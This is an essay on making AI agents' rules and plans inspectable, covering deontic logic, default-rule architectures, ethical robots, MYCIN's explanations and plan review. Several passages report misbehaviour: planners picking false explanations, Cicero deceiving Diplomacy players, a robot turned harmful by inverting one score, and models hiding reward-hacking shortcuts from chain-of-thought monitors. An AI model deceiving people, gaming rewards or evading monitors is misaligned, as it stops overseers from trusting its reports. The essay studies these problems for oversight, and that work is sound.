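Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. The standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, adds one operator to ordinary logic. Op means that p is obligatory. An action or state p is forbidden if O¬p, and permissible if ¬O¬p. Two axioms matter most here:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "p implies q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
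- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Obligations never conflict.

In this logic, anything that follows from an obligation is also obligatory. "The agent backs up the paper" implies "the agent backs up the paper or deletes it", so an agent with a duty to back up the paper also has a duty to back it up or delete it. It can fulfil this second duty by deleting the paper. Alf Ross raised this problem in 1941, using the example of a letter that someone ought to post but burns instead.

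In this logic, p is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, meaning every possible situation in which all the actual obligations are met. The logic is therefore poorly suited to duties that arise from a failure, such as apologising for a broken promise, because nobody breaks a promise or apologises for breaking one in an acceptable world.

### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a situation with four statements:

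1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

Nothing about this is strange or contradictory. But let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", and the standard logic gives:

```
1. O g
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O ¬t
4. ¬g
5. O g → O t       from 2, by K
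6. O t             from 1 and 5
7. O ¬t            from 3 and 4
8. ¬O ¬t           from 6, by D
```

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other.

An obvious fix is to give statements 2 and 3 the same logical form. If statement 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), the contradiction disappears, but the new formula adds nothing because it already follows from statement 1. So does O(¬g → b), where b means that Jones burns the neighbours' house down. If statement 2 becomes g → Ot instead, it is also redundant. It follows from statement 4, because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its condition is false.

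The disk agent can run into the same contradiction. Suppose it has three rules: the agent ought to keep the paper safe; it ought to be that, if the paper is safe, the agent sends no loss notice; and if the paper is not safe, the agent ought to send one. The contradiction arises only once the paper is lost, which is when the agent needs the third rule.

In classical logic, a single contradiction makes every conclusion derivable. Suppose a rule set implies both A and ¬A, and let B be any statement at all. From A, it follows that A or B is true. Since ¬A rules out the first option, B must be true. If B is "the agent ought to delete every file", a logic engine can now prove it. A checker would accept the proof, just as Lean would accept a theorem with contradictory assumptions. (A simple engine like MYCIN's only fires the rules it has, so it would merely conclude that it should and shouldn't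 send the notice.)

Dropping axiom D does not solve the problem. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) give an example in which you have promised to meet Sam for a drink and promised someone else that you won't, so you ought to meet Sam and ought not to meet Sam. The first duty implies that you ought to meet Sam or throw Sam into a canal. You can fulfil this duty without meeting Sam, so the logic can combine it with the second duty to conclude that you ought to both meet Sam or throw Sam into a canal, and not meet Sam. It follows that you ought to throw Sam into a canal. A ban on combining contradictory duties would not block this argument, because the duties it combines do not contradict each other.

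### Conditional duties and rules that yield

One repair adds an operator for conditional duties. O(q | p) means that q ought to be the case if p is. On an early account by Bengt Hansson, O(q | p) is true if q holds in the best worlds where p holds. Jones goes and tells the neighbours in the best worlds overall, but he doesn't tell them in the best worlds where he stays at home. The two duties concern different worlds, so they don't contradict each other.

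It is hard to decide when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. If the truth of its condition p is always enough, then a person who is going to commit a murder acquires a duty to commit it gently, although they could still refrain. A common compromise requires p to be settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This matters for planners because they predict their own actions. An agent that plans to delete the only copy of some data should not be able to derive a duty to send a loss notice and then count sending it in the plan's favor. Under the compromise, that duty begins only when the loss is beyond repair.

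John Horty's approach treats rules as defaults, which supply reasons that stronger reasons can defeat. In Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a theory consists of known facts, default rules and a priority order among the rules. To find out which rules should guide the agent, take a candidate set S of rules and test each rule in the theory:

- It is triggered if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of S.
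- It is conflicted if the facts and the conclusions of S imply the opposite of its conclusion.
- It is defeated if a stronger triggered rule has a conclusion that implies the opposite.

A rule passes if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. S is stable if it contains exactly the rules that pass. (Horty adds a further condition to exclude rules that support only themselves.)

Suppose R1 requires the agent to delete `paper` if the disk is nearly full, and R2, which has higher priority, forbids deleting it if there is no other copy. Suppose also that both conditions hold.

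| Candidate set S | Rules that pass | Stable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| empty | R2 | no |
| R1 | none | no |
| R2 | R2 | yes |
| R1 and R2 | none | no |

Only the set containing R2 is stable, so the agent keeps the paper. If R1 and R2 were ordinary implications, they would contradict each other and any statement would follow from them. R2 is also more flexible than a `dont-disturb` constraint, because a designer can add a stronger rule for the case where the owner asks the agent to erase every copy.

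If nobody ranks R1 and R2, there are two stable sets, one containing each rule. A designer can treat both duties as real, or accept only what all the stable sets have in common, which here leaves the agent with no instruction about the paper. In his review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason doubts that either option suits an agent that has to act, because what several plans have in common may not be a workable plan. Ranking every pair of rules would resolve such conflicts, but Nair and Horty argue that some reasons have no ranking. Their examples include Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, and someone who has promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins.

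Ranking reasons by priority also doesn't let weaker reasons combine to outweigh a stronger one. Nair and Horty imagine someone who would not make an inconvenient trip to a wedding to see either of two aunts alone, but would make it to see both. In a priority list, the inconvenience outranks each aunt separately, so the person stays home even if both aunts will be there. The designer can add a rule for seeing both aunts, but would need many such rules if many weak reasons can combine.

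Horty also allows one rule to remove another from consideration, as when a colonel tells soldiers to ignore a major's order. In the basic version of the theory, even a weak rule can exclude a stronger one. This is a serious flaw for an agent that takes rules from several people. A low-ranking rule to ignore R2 would let the agent delete the paper, even though that rule could never defeat R2 directly. Horty tentatively suggests writing protection against exclusion into the stronger rule.

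### GRACE: separating reasons from goals

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, build an agent architecture on Horty's logic. They object to designs that combine the pursuit of goals with moral and legal requirements in a single policy, because nobody can then inspect or contest the requirements separately. GRACE divides the work among three modules:

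- The Moral Module uses default rules to work out which types of action are permissible, such as protecting private data or reporting a risk of harm.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which may be a language model. It chooses a specific action that serves the goal and fits a permissible type.
- The Guard checks that action before it runs and can block it.

People correct the system through a role called the Moral Advisor, which an overseer, a user or an expert committee could fill. The advisor identifies the wrong action, the type of action the system should have taken, and the reason. Unlike with a single neural policy, people can then locate the mistake. If the Moral Module had not permitted that type of action, the rules are at fault; otherwise, the fault lies with the other two modules.

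Jahn and colleagues describe a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It must protect private data and follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second rule has priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the only permissible type of action is to protect it. The assistant cannot alert anyone effectively and does nothing.

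The advisor objects that the agent should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above every rule that applied in the criticised case. Only the privacy rule had applied, so the new rule outranks the privacy rule but is not ranked against the rule about the patient's wishes.

Then a patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. The new rule defeats the privacy rule, but it conflicts with the rule about the patient's wishes, and neither of those two has priority. The Moral Module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the request. The Decision-Making Module chooses to report, and the Guard checks that the number to be called is an emergency number.

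The example ends better than the rules guarantee. One extra sentence from the patient made inaction permissible again and left the choice to the neural part of the system, whose reasoning is hardest to inspect. Anyone who reads the priority order can see that it does not rank harm against wishes, and can fix this before a patient sends such a message. But the first correction came only after the assistant had failed someone, so developers would need to run many simulated cases before letting real patients use such a system. The rules also depend on grounding, because some component has to recognise from a message that harm is foreseeable.

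The therapy assistant is only a design so far. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full implementation. They have not yet measured how much the rules reduce performance or how reliably agents follow them in new situations, nor have they tested whether real overseers can give usable corrections.

### A robot between two people in danger

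Experiments with physical robots began earlier and used much simpler rules. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator that predicted what would happen to it and to others nearby if it took each of its possible actions. In their introductory example, a robot and a person are near a hole, and danger is rated from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
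| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under this rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, risking a slow collision to keep the person out of the hole. The rule is based on outcomes rather than duties. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* says this choice is practical because a simulation can estimate consequences, while an ethics of duty is much harder to build.

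In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person and the hole was virtual. Every half second, the simulator simulated the next ten seconds. On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one other robot headed for the hole, the first robot intercepted it in every run.

The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one robot about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in the other 14 runs. In one of these, it could not choose between the robots, tried to reach both, and arrived too late for each. Winfield (2014) described marked dithering in another of these runs.

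Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful rescues to noise. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the simulator sometimes detected danger to one of them first. By the time it detected danger to the other, the first rescue was under way. In a perfectly symmetrical case, the rule, much like two unranked defaults, doesn't determine what to do. It also doesn't take the previous decision into account, so the choice of which robot to rescue can change every half second. A rule to finish one rescue before starting another would probably have saved more robots, though nobody tested this.

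Formal methods can check such a rule but can't supply the missing priority. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) builds an executable model of the robot's decision process and verifies that the robot chooses actions that keep people safe when it can. Its language for writing such rules ranks individuals first and outcomes second, which could break the tie between two people in danger, but only if somebody decides in advance whom to put first.

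### One changed line

*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) presents a more general version of the design. An Ethical Layer predicts the results of possible actions and compares those results with a set of rules. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) then tested how easily someone could turn such a robot against the person it was meant to help.

The experiment used two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, and two buttons on the floor. One robot played a person who had to guess which button would bring a reward. The other, the assistant, had the answer. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either one. It used the "person's" direction of movement to predict where they were heading, and chose its action by scoring how desirable each predicted outcome was.

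In the original program, the assistant stayed out of the way if the person was heading for the right button, and waved and pointed to the right one if they were heading for the wrong one. Changing one line in the score calculation made the assistant competitive. It went to the rewarded button itself and blocked the person if they were going there too. Another change to the same line made it aggressive, so that it pointed people away from the right button and did nothing if they were already making a mistake.

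For the aggressive robot, the change amounts to putting a minus sign in front of the score. The simulator and the knowledge of what people want stay the same, because a robot needs the same predictions to harm someone effectively as to help them. The test was a laboratory game with a simple stand-in for a person, who was expected to follow the assistant's pointing, but more trials are hardly needed to show that the edit is easy.

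Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways this could happen outside the laboratory. A manufacturer could build in behavior that exploits customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings by accident or on purpose, and an attacker could change the rules across a whole fleet of cars. They argue that gathering a robot's ethics into a few rules makes it uniquely vulnerable to such an attack. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), they still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation governed their use. By 2018, they thought the risks raised "serious doubts over the wisdom of embedding ethical decision making" in safety-critical robots.

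Their remedies have drawbacks. Hard-coding the rules keeps users from changing them, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct, and ease of correction is much of the reason for having readable rules. They also suggest that a robot confirm its rules with a secure server and run without explicit ethics if the check fails. An attacker who couldn't change the rules could then disable them by blocking the connection. It would be better for the robot to stop when the check fails, if stopping is safe.

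The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one Vanderelst and Winfield draw. The assistant turned aggressive because its module scored every outcome by how good it was for the person, so reversing the score gave it the goal of harming them. Tampering with a prohibition is less dangerous. If the `dont-disturb` constraint on files is deleted, the planner might destroy the paper but would not aim to. Negating the protected condition gives a rule that files without any copy must stay that way, which is useless but mostly harmless. A designer worried about sabotage therefore has reason to prefer prohibitions to scores, although prohibitions alone would not have made the first robot rescue anyone.

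Learned values can also be inverted, since anyone who can retrain a network can train it on bad examples. That takes more work than editing a line, but the result is harder to find. A reviewer can see the new minus sign by comparing two versions of a rule file, but comparing two sets of network weights doesn't show what millions of changed numbers do.

### Explicit rules and learned values

The best argument for learning values from examples is that it covers more situations than rules written in advance. A language model asked about the patient in the park does not need to learn from a previous failure that the danger matters more than keeping a location private. Written rules have to anticipate the relevant features of every situation, which Jahn and colleagues consider unrealistic for general-purpose systems. Learning good defaults from experience is also hard because, as Thomason points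 out, it is unclear how an agent would distinguish evidence that a default is wrong from an exception to it.

Learned values also cope better with reasons that combine, as in the example of the two aunts. They nearly always produce some answer, which helps when a delay could kill people. But the answer may not show that two serious considerations were close to balanced, and nobody can look up how the model resolved the conflict. When two rules are unranked, a reviewer can at least see that a person still has to decide between them.

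Explicit rules make an agent more predictable than learned values do. Given the same facts, the rules permit the same actions, so a developer can work out which actions are allowed before any patient or passenger is involved. With learned values, the developer has statistics about the agent's behavior instead. Jahn and colleagues cite Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, which predicted such judgments accurately but had systematic biases. Combining it with symbolic reasoning made it more consistent and more robust to adversarial cases. Constitutional AI starts from written principles, but a neural network still interprets them, so a developer can't tell exactly what the model will do by reading them.

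Predictability seems to matter more than covering every situation when an action is easy to define and impossible to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A short list of rules would miss most of what matters in a conversation with a patient, so rules are better used there to limit a model that has learned what they leave out.

Someone also needs the authority to change the rules. Jahn and colleagues give the Moral Advisor the final say but don't specify who that is. If it is the patient, they can add a rule that the assistant must never report them. A hospital would probably want patients to control which topics the assistant raises, and clinicians to control what it does in an emergency. Designers can record this division in explicit rules by giving each rule a named owner and a priority that reflects the owner's authority. With learned values, much of the authority belongs to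 the people who chose and rated the training examples. A hospital that disagrees with one judgment can ask the developer to retrain the model, but neither can be sure that only that judgment will change.

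## Reading the agent's plans and explanations

Anyone with the authority to correct an agent needs to know what it is going to do, preferably in advance. A planner helps with this because it finishes the whole plan before the agent takes the first step. In the earlier example where the only tape held a colleague's `report`, the planner returned three actions:

```
wipe_tape
archive(paper)
delete(paper)
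```

An executor performs the plan's actions in order, so the plan is always an accurate account of them, whereas people's accounts of what they are doing and why are often wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the computation that produced the behavior. A plan is faithful to the symbolic part of the agent because that part produces the plan and the executor runs it.

### What a reviewer can do with a plan

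A reviewer can replay the plan in the domain model, without touching a real file, and compare the last state with the first:

```
lost:     on_disk(paper), on_tape(report)
gained:   on_tape(paper), low_use
```

The names of the three actions don't show what happens to the report, but the comparison lists it as lost. Nothing has happened yet, so refusing the plan only causes a delay.

The reviewer can also edit the plan, for instance by adding a step that first copies the report to another machine, and have a validator check the result. The validator confirms only that the edited plan reaches the goal. If the reviewer tries to save the report by removing the first two lines, the validator accepts the remaining plan, `delete(paper)`.

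All this assumes that the agent runs the plan it showed. Many agents replan when an action fails, and nobody has reviewed the new plan.

A plan also doesn't show where its symbols came from. If a neural network labeled the tape as holding only the report, the plan includes that as a fact, and a reasoning shortcut behind the label would not show up. Marra and colleagues make the same point about explanations from hybrid systems, which are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. They suggest studying the network with other methods, such as identifying the circuits inside it. They also note that the symbolic part has to be present when the system runs. If developers use rules only as a penalty during training, there is no chain of symbols to inspect afterwards.

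The comparison shows only effects included in the model. If whoever wrote `wipe_tape` left out the loss of the tape's contents, the comparison would show one file moving from disk to tape, and the reviewer would have no reason to object.

The plan also doesn't record the alternatives. The planner may have passed over a blank tape in the cupboard because fetching it takes an extra step. The reviewer can find this out by forbidding `wipe_tape` and running the planner again. If it returns a plan with one more step, the reviewer knows that the report can be saved by taking one extra step. If an exhaustive search finds nothing, the model contains no other way to reach the goal. But no plan will include asking the colleague whether the report still matters unless somebody has added that action to the model.

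### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN let physicians put questions of this sort to it during a consultation. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how it worked. As the program ran, it built a history tree, in which each node was a goal, along with the rules it had tried for that goal and whether they had succeeded. In their example, MYCIN is trying to identify an organism and has just asked its fifteenth question. The relevant branch of the tree looks like this:

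```
identity of organism 1                      by Rule 3
  category of organism 1                    by Rule 37
    infection acquired in hospital?         question 15
```

A physician can type WHY to ask what the question is for. MYCIN then goes up one level and prints Rule 37 in English, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY goes up another level, to Rule 3, which uses that category to identify the organism.

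HOW goes in the opposite direction. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

The tree also keeps the rules that failed and the condition on which each one failed. MYCIN can therefore answer some questions about conclusions it did not reach, which would not be possible with a plan alone. In one session, a user asks whether MYCIN considered that the patient might be taking steroids. It replies that Rule 543 could have used that fact, but that the fact was already known to be false. In response to a follow-up question, it cites Rule 395 as the source of that conclusion.

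The English in these answers came from the rules themselves. MYCIN's rules used a library of about 60 basic functions, each with a template for translating it into English, so a new rule built from them needed no separate description, and the explanation of a rule always matched the rule. But MYCIN could not read the code of its inference engine, so programmers built their knowledge of the engine into the routines that answered questions. If somebody changed the engine and forgot to update those routines, the explanations could become wrong.

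### The medicine missing from the rules

William Clancey, who worked on this facility, later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reports surprise at how little the explanations could help a student.

One of MYCIN's rules forbids prescribing tetracycline to a patient under eight, because the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN can print the rule and show where it used it, but it can't give the reason, which isn't in the rule. This matters to physicians as well as students. A physician who knows the reason can decide to accept stained teeth to cure a dangerous infection when no other drug will work. Someone who has only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would damage the child's teeth or be fatal.

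When Clancey's group asked the physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave a reason slowly and tentatively. Experts stop thinking about the intermediate steps because those steps are the same for every patient, so leaving them out was not careless.

Other conditions have a purpose that is easy to mistake. One rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there only to keep MYCIN from asking about alcoholism in children, but a reader could think that age affects the disease. The condition depends on the assumption that nobody under 17 is an alcoholic, which a reader checking the medicine could easily overlook.

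The numbers have a similar problem. Clancey found that in MYCIN's causal rules, a figure such as 0.4 beside a diagnosis reflected both how likely the diagnosis was and how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. An expert might raise the number for a rare infection because missing it would be disastrous. A reader who takes the number as only a measure of likelihood would miss that judgment about what matters.

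MYCIN's strategy was missing as well. The order of its questions depended on the order of the conditions in a rule, which an author could have chosen for good reasons without recording them. MYCIN tried the rules themselves in numerical order, which reflected when people had entered them and had no medical basis. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A student who took that order for a diagnostic method would be mistaken.

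Clancey addressed this by storing additional knowledge beside the rules. A demonstration program restated the data in 40 meningitis rules as steps in a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to a certain bacterium, the program explained that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know the remaining steps, such as how the organism gets from the lungs to the brain's lining.

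Such explanations have no natural end. The one for tetracycline can go down to the chemistry of how the drug binds, and where to stop depends on what the reader already knows. Clancey also advised against replacing the rules with the full causal story, because many of its steps can't be observed in a patient and experts don't diagnose that way.

In the 1970s the group had thought of such an explanation as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead called it a design rationale, written after the fact. It helps later readers improve the rule and understand why somebody wrote it, but doesn't prove the rule correct.

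A written reason for each rule is still worth having, and it takes only one sentence. When the office in the earlier example moved its files to encrypted storage, nobody could tell from the constraint `on_tape(f) or on_disk(f)` whether it should protect the encryption key too. A note reading "so that the owner can always open the file" would have shown that it should.

### Taking the names away

Physicians who read MYCIN's rules knew what the words meant, and MYCIN got many of its facts from people who used those words in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott warned about wishful mnemonics in programs that had only the words, and proposed a test. *Truly Part of You* quotes the test with the example of a program that represents happiness by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested renaming the second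 node G1073 and seeing whether the programmer still admired the system. McDermott also advised a researcher with a main loop called UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and then try to convince somebody that it implements some part of understanding, in a passage quoted by *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

John Wentworth turns this test into an argument about AI safety in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small causal diagram of the kind Judea Pearl uses. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. The diagram seems easy to understand with its original labels, but if they were replaced with random strings, nobody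 could tell which of the two situations it described.

To interpret a neural network, researchers try to find out what its parts correspond to, such as whether a particular neuron responds to trees. Wentworth argues that a logical or causal model poses the same problem, because someone has to establish that the node labelled `tree` tracks trees, and the label doesn't show that it does. Wentworth even suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because at least nobody thinks they know what an unlabelled neuron means just by looking at it.

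The argument applies to plans too. With the names removed, the reviewer's comparison might correctly list `p5(y)` as lost, but the reviewer could not know that this meant losing the only copy of somebody's report.

One commenter replied to Wentworth by comparing how many unlabelled parts a causal model and a neural network need for the same problem. A causal model with 5 parts is easier to understand than a neural network with 5,000, but nobody will understand either if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The commenter thought that a general AI would have too many parts to understand whichever method people used, and would have preferred a title like "logical systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

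Another reply was that even a large model with meaningless labels works in a known way. If researchers discovered that part of a neural network was running a standard method of probabilistic inference on some large internal model, that would be a big advance, even if the internal model remained obscure. Anyone who builds a system from such a model and method has that knowledge from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this reply. Similarly, an inspector who can't read any of a planner's fluents still knows that the program is searching for a sequence of actions that makes G true, and can be fairly sure that it is doing nothing else.

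Another commenter thought deep networks are hard to read because they are learned. In principle, people could choose the meaning of each neuron in advance and set the weights by hand, and the resulting network would be readable. Logical models seem clearer because people usually build them by hand. Commenters gave large hand-built examples, including the Unity game engine and Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image. No single person understands all of such a program, but each part has an intended purpose that people can look up.

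This last reply seems to me the most useful for judging an agent, because it separates cases that Wentworth treats alike. In the disk domain, people can check what `on_tape(paper)` means, because a person chose the name and a short piece of code sets its value by looking in the tape catalogue, which anyone can compare with the tape. If a program learned ten thousand fluents from video and a language model then named them, Wentworth would be right, and the names could make matters worse.

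### Whether a readable agent can be as capable

Even if hand-built systems are easier to read, perhaps none can do what neural networks do. Some commenters on Wentworth's post hope that learning programs can write ordinary, readable code. One sceptic accepted this for a program that recognises handwritten characters, but doubted that it would work for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. Such a model would have to represent everything from the usual colour of tires to which inequality to try on a certain type of math problem. Naming all its parts seems hard, partly because many of a great physicist's hunches have no name in English.

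A readable equivalent may also exist that nobody can find. One common type of neural network can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree may be astronomically large, and a program that searched for it directly, without training the network first, might never finish. Chess is a similar case. Programmers wrote functions for evaluating positions using terms they understood, and these worked well for decades until learned evaluation replaced them.

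None of this proves that readable systems have to be weaker. People stopped refining hand-written chess evaluation once networks did better, so nobody knows how strong it could have become. In both examples, the difficult part is knowledge or perception. A designer can leave that part to a network and still keep the goal, the constraints and the plan readable, but won't know how the network arrived at the facts.

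A system can be too large for a person to follow even when every part of it is symbolic. Marra and colleagues mention solvers that handle problems with millions of variables, which no person could do. A plan with 3,000 steps is perfectly faithful but almost useless to read. Mathematicians deal with long Lean proofs by reading the statement and letting the kernel check the steps. Similarly, a program can replay a long plan and pick out what a person needs to see, such as every fluent that was true at the start and is false at the end, and every action that no other action can undo. But a reviewer who relies more on such a selection also depends more on whoever makes it.

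### Explanations chosen to persuade

Planning researchers have studied how an agent should choose what to tell people about a plan. According to one influential account, a plan puzzles a user because the user understands the situation differently from the agent. To explain the plan, the agent looks for a small set of corrections to the user's understanding that would make the plan look like the best one to the user.

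Suppose the user expects the agent to archive the paper on the fast tape drive, but it uses the slow one. The user believes that the paper takes up 1 gigabyte and that the fast drive's tape has 4 gigabytes free. In fact, the paper takes up 3 gigabytes and the tape has 2 free. To explain its choice truthfully, the agent has to correct both beliefs, because with either correction alone the paper would still seem to fit. But the agent could also give a shorter, false explanation by telling the user that the fast drive is broken.

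Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati examined this possibility in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019). An honest program may add to the user's picture only what is in its own model. If a designer lifts this restriction, the same search produces lies, and may select them over true explanations because they are simpler. This can happen without bad intentions or a mistake in the model. The designer may want short explanations, or may think the team will work better if people don't argue with the plan. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with doctors who keep the truth from a patient for the patient's own good.

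Explicit models make this kind of lie easy to prevent. A few lines of code can check that each fact in an explanation is also in the agent's model, and "the fast drive is broken" would fail this check. The check is harder if a language model turns the facts into prose, because it may add something. Omissions are harder to prevent. The correct explanation about the two drives fully answers the user's question but leaves out that the agent wiped the slow drive's tape to make room.

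### Cicero's changing intentions

The best-known hybrid agent that had to talk about its own plans is Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, describes how Cicero combined a planner with a language model. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chose Cicero's moves. Before Cicero wrote to another player, the planner gave the language model an intent, which consisted of the moves Cicero was planning and the moves it wanted from that player. The language model had learned from human games to write messages that fit such intents, and filters removed many of those that didn't.

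In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. The researchers described its dialogue as largely honest and helpful. In their view, it did not set out to betray anyone, since its messages matched its plans when it sent them. But the planner ran again as new messages came in, and earlier messages did not constrain the new plan. Cicero could promise to support an ally, find a better move a few minutes later, and attack that ally.

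In *AI Deception* (2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues reject the description of Cicero as honest. They point to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved there, and told Germany that England believed it. They argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made the arrangement with Germany before the promise to England. They add that honesty includes keeping commitments, so an agent that drops them whenever something better turns up is not honest.

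In a later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen games between people and Cicero. They concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was rather poor at both persuasion and deception.

The two sides disagree partly because they define deception differently. If deception requires a plan to mislead, most of Cicero's broken promises don't qualify, although the North Sea case is hard to excuse. Cicero did deceive people regularly if deception means leading them to rely on something the agent won't do, and the link between its planner and its messages did not prevent this. The North Sea promise may have got past the filters because an intent is a list of moves. A promise to help if somebody attacks is conditional, so the list may have contained nothing that contradicted it.

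An agent's plan can accurately report what the agent intends now and still be a poor guide to what it will do in an hour. Anyone reviewing the plan is therefore in a similar position to Cicero's allies. This is easier to fix than in Diplomacy, because software can restrict the agent to the plan the reviewer approved. Meta's researchers could have made Cicero keep its promises in the same way, though it would probably have lost more games.

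### Compared with the written reasoning of language models

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. It covers far more than a plan does, including doubts, rejected options and guesses about what the user wants. But the model does not execute its chain of thought the way an executor runs a plan. The text influences what the model does next, and the model can also do things it never wrote down.

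Google found a clear example by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run of this kind, which did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

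If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and mentions stayed about constant there, so the penalty probably caused the increase. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor would have remained useful, but it would have made the trend look much better than it was.

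A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalize the text. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to game their tasks. When training included a term that discouraged a model from moving far from its original behavior, the model gamed the task while its written reasoning described solving it properly.

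The trend is also unfavourable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some design changes improve the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve the second. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its written reasoning at release, but nobody knew because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible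 to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

A penalty affects a planner differently. If a designer makes `delete` expensive, the planner may free the space with `overwrite` instead, which does the same damage. But `overwrite` then appears in the plan, because the planner can't perform an action that isn't in it, and the lost file appears in the comparison of states.

A hybrid agent can lose this advantage if its network keeps learning. Suppose reviewers reject every plan that would wipe a tape with files on it, and each rejection lowers the score on which the perception network trains. The network could raise its score by reporting that such tapes are empty. The plans would look better and better, much as the reasoning did in Google's training run, but the fault would have moved to the perception network, which the plans don't explain. It therefore seems wise to train that network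 only on whether its reports are true, not on reviewers' decisions.

### A procedure for reviewing a plan

For a plan that could do lasting damage, a reviewer can work through the following steps.

1. Get the plan itself and the domain model. If there is also a summary in ordinary language, leave it until the end and check it against the plan.
2. Replay the plan and list everything that changes between the first state and the last, beginning with what is lost. Look at the states in between as well, since the only copy of a file may be at risk for a while even if it is safe at the end.
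3. Mark each action that no other action can undo. For each of these, find out where the facts in its preconditions came from, and check them in the world if a network supplied them. Before the agent wipes a tape, somebody should look at what is on it.
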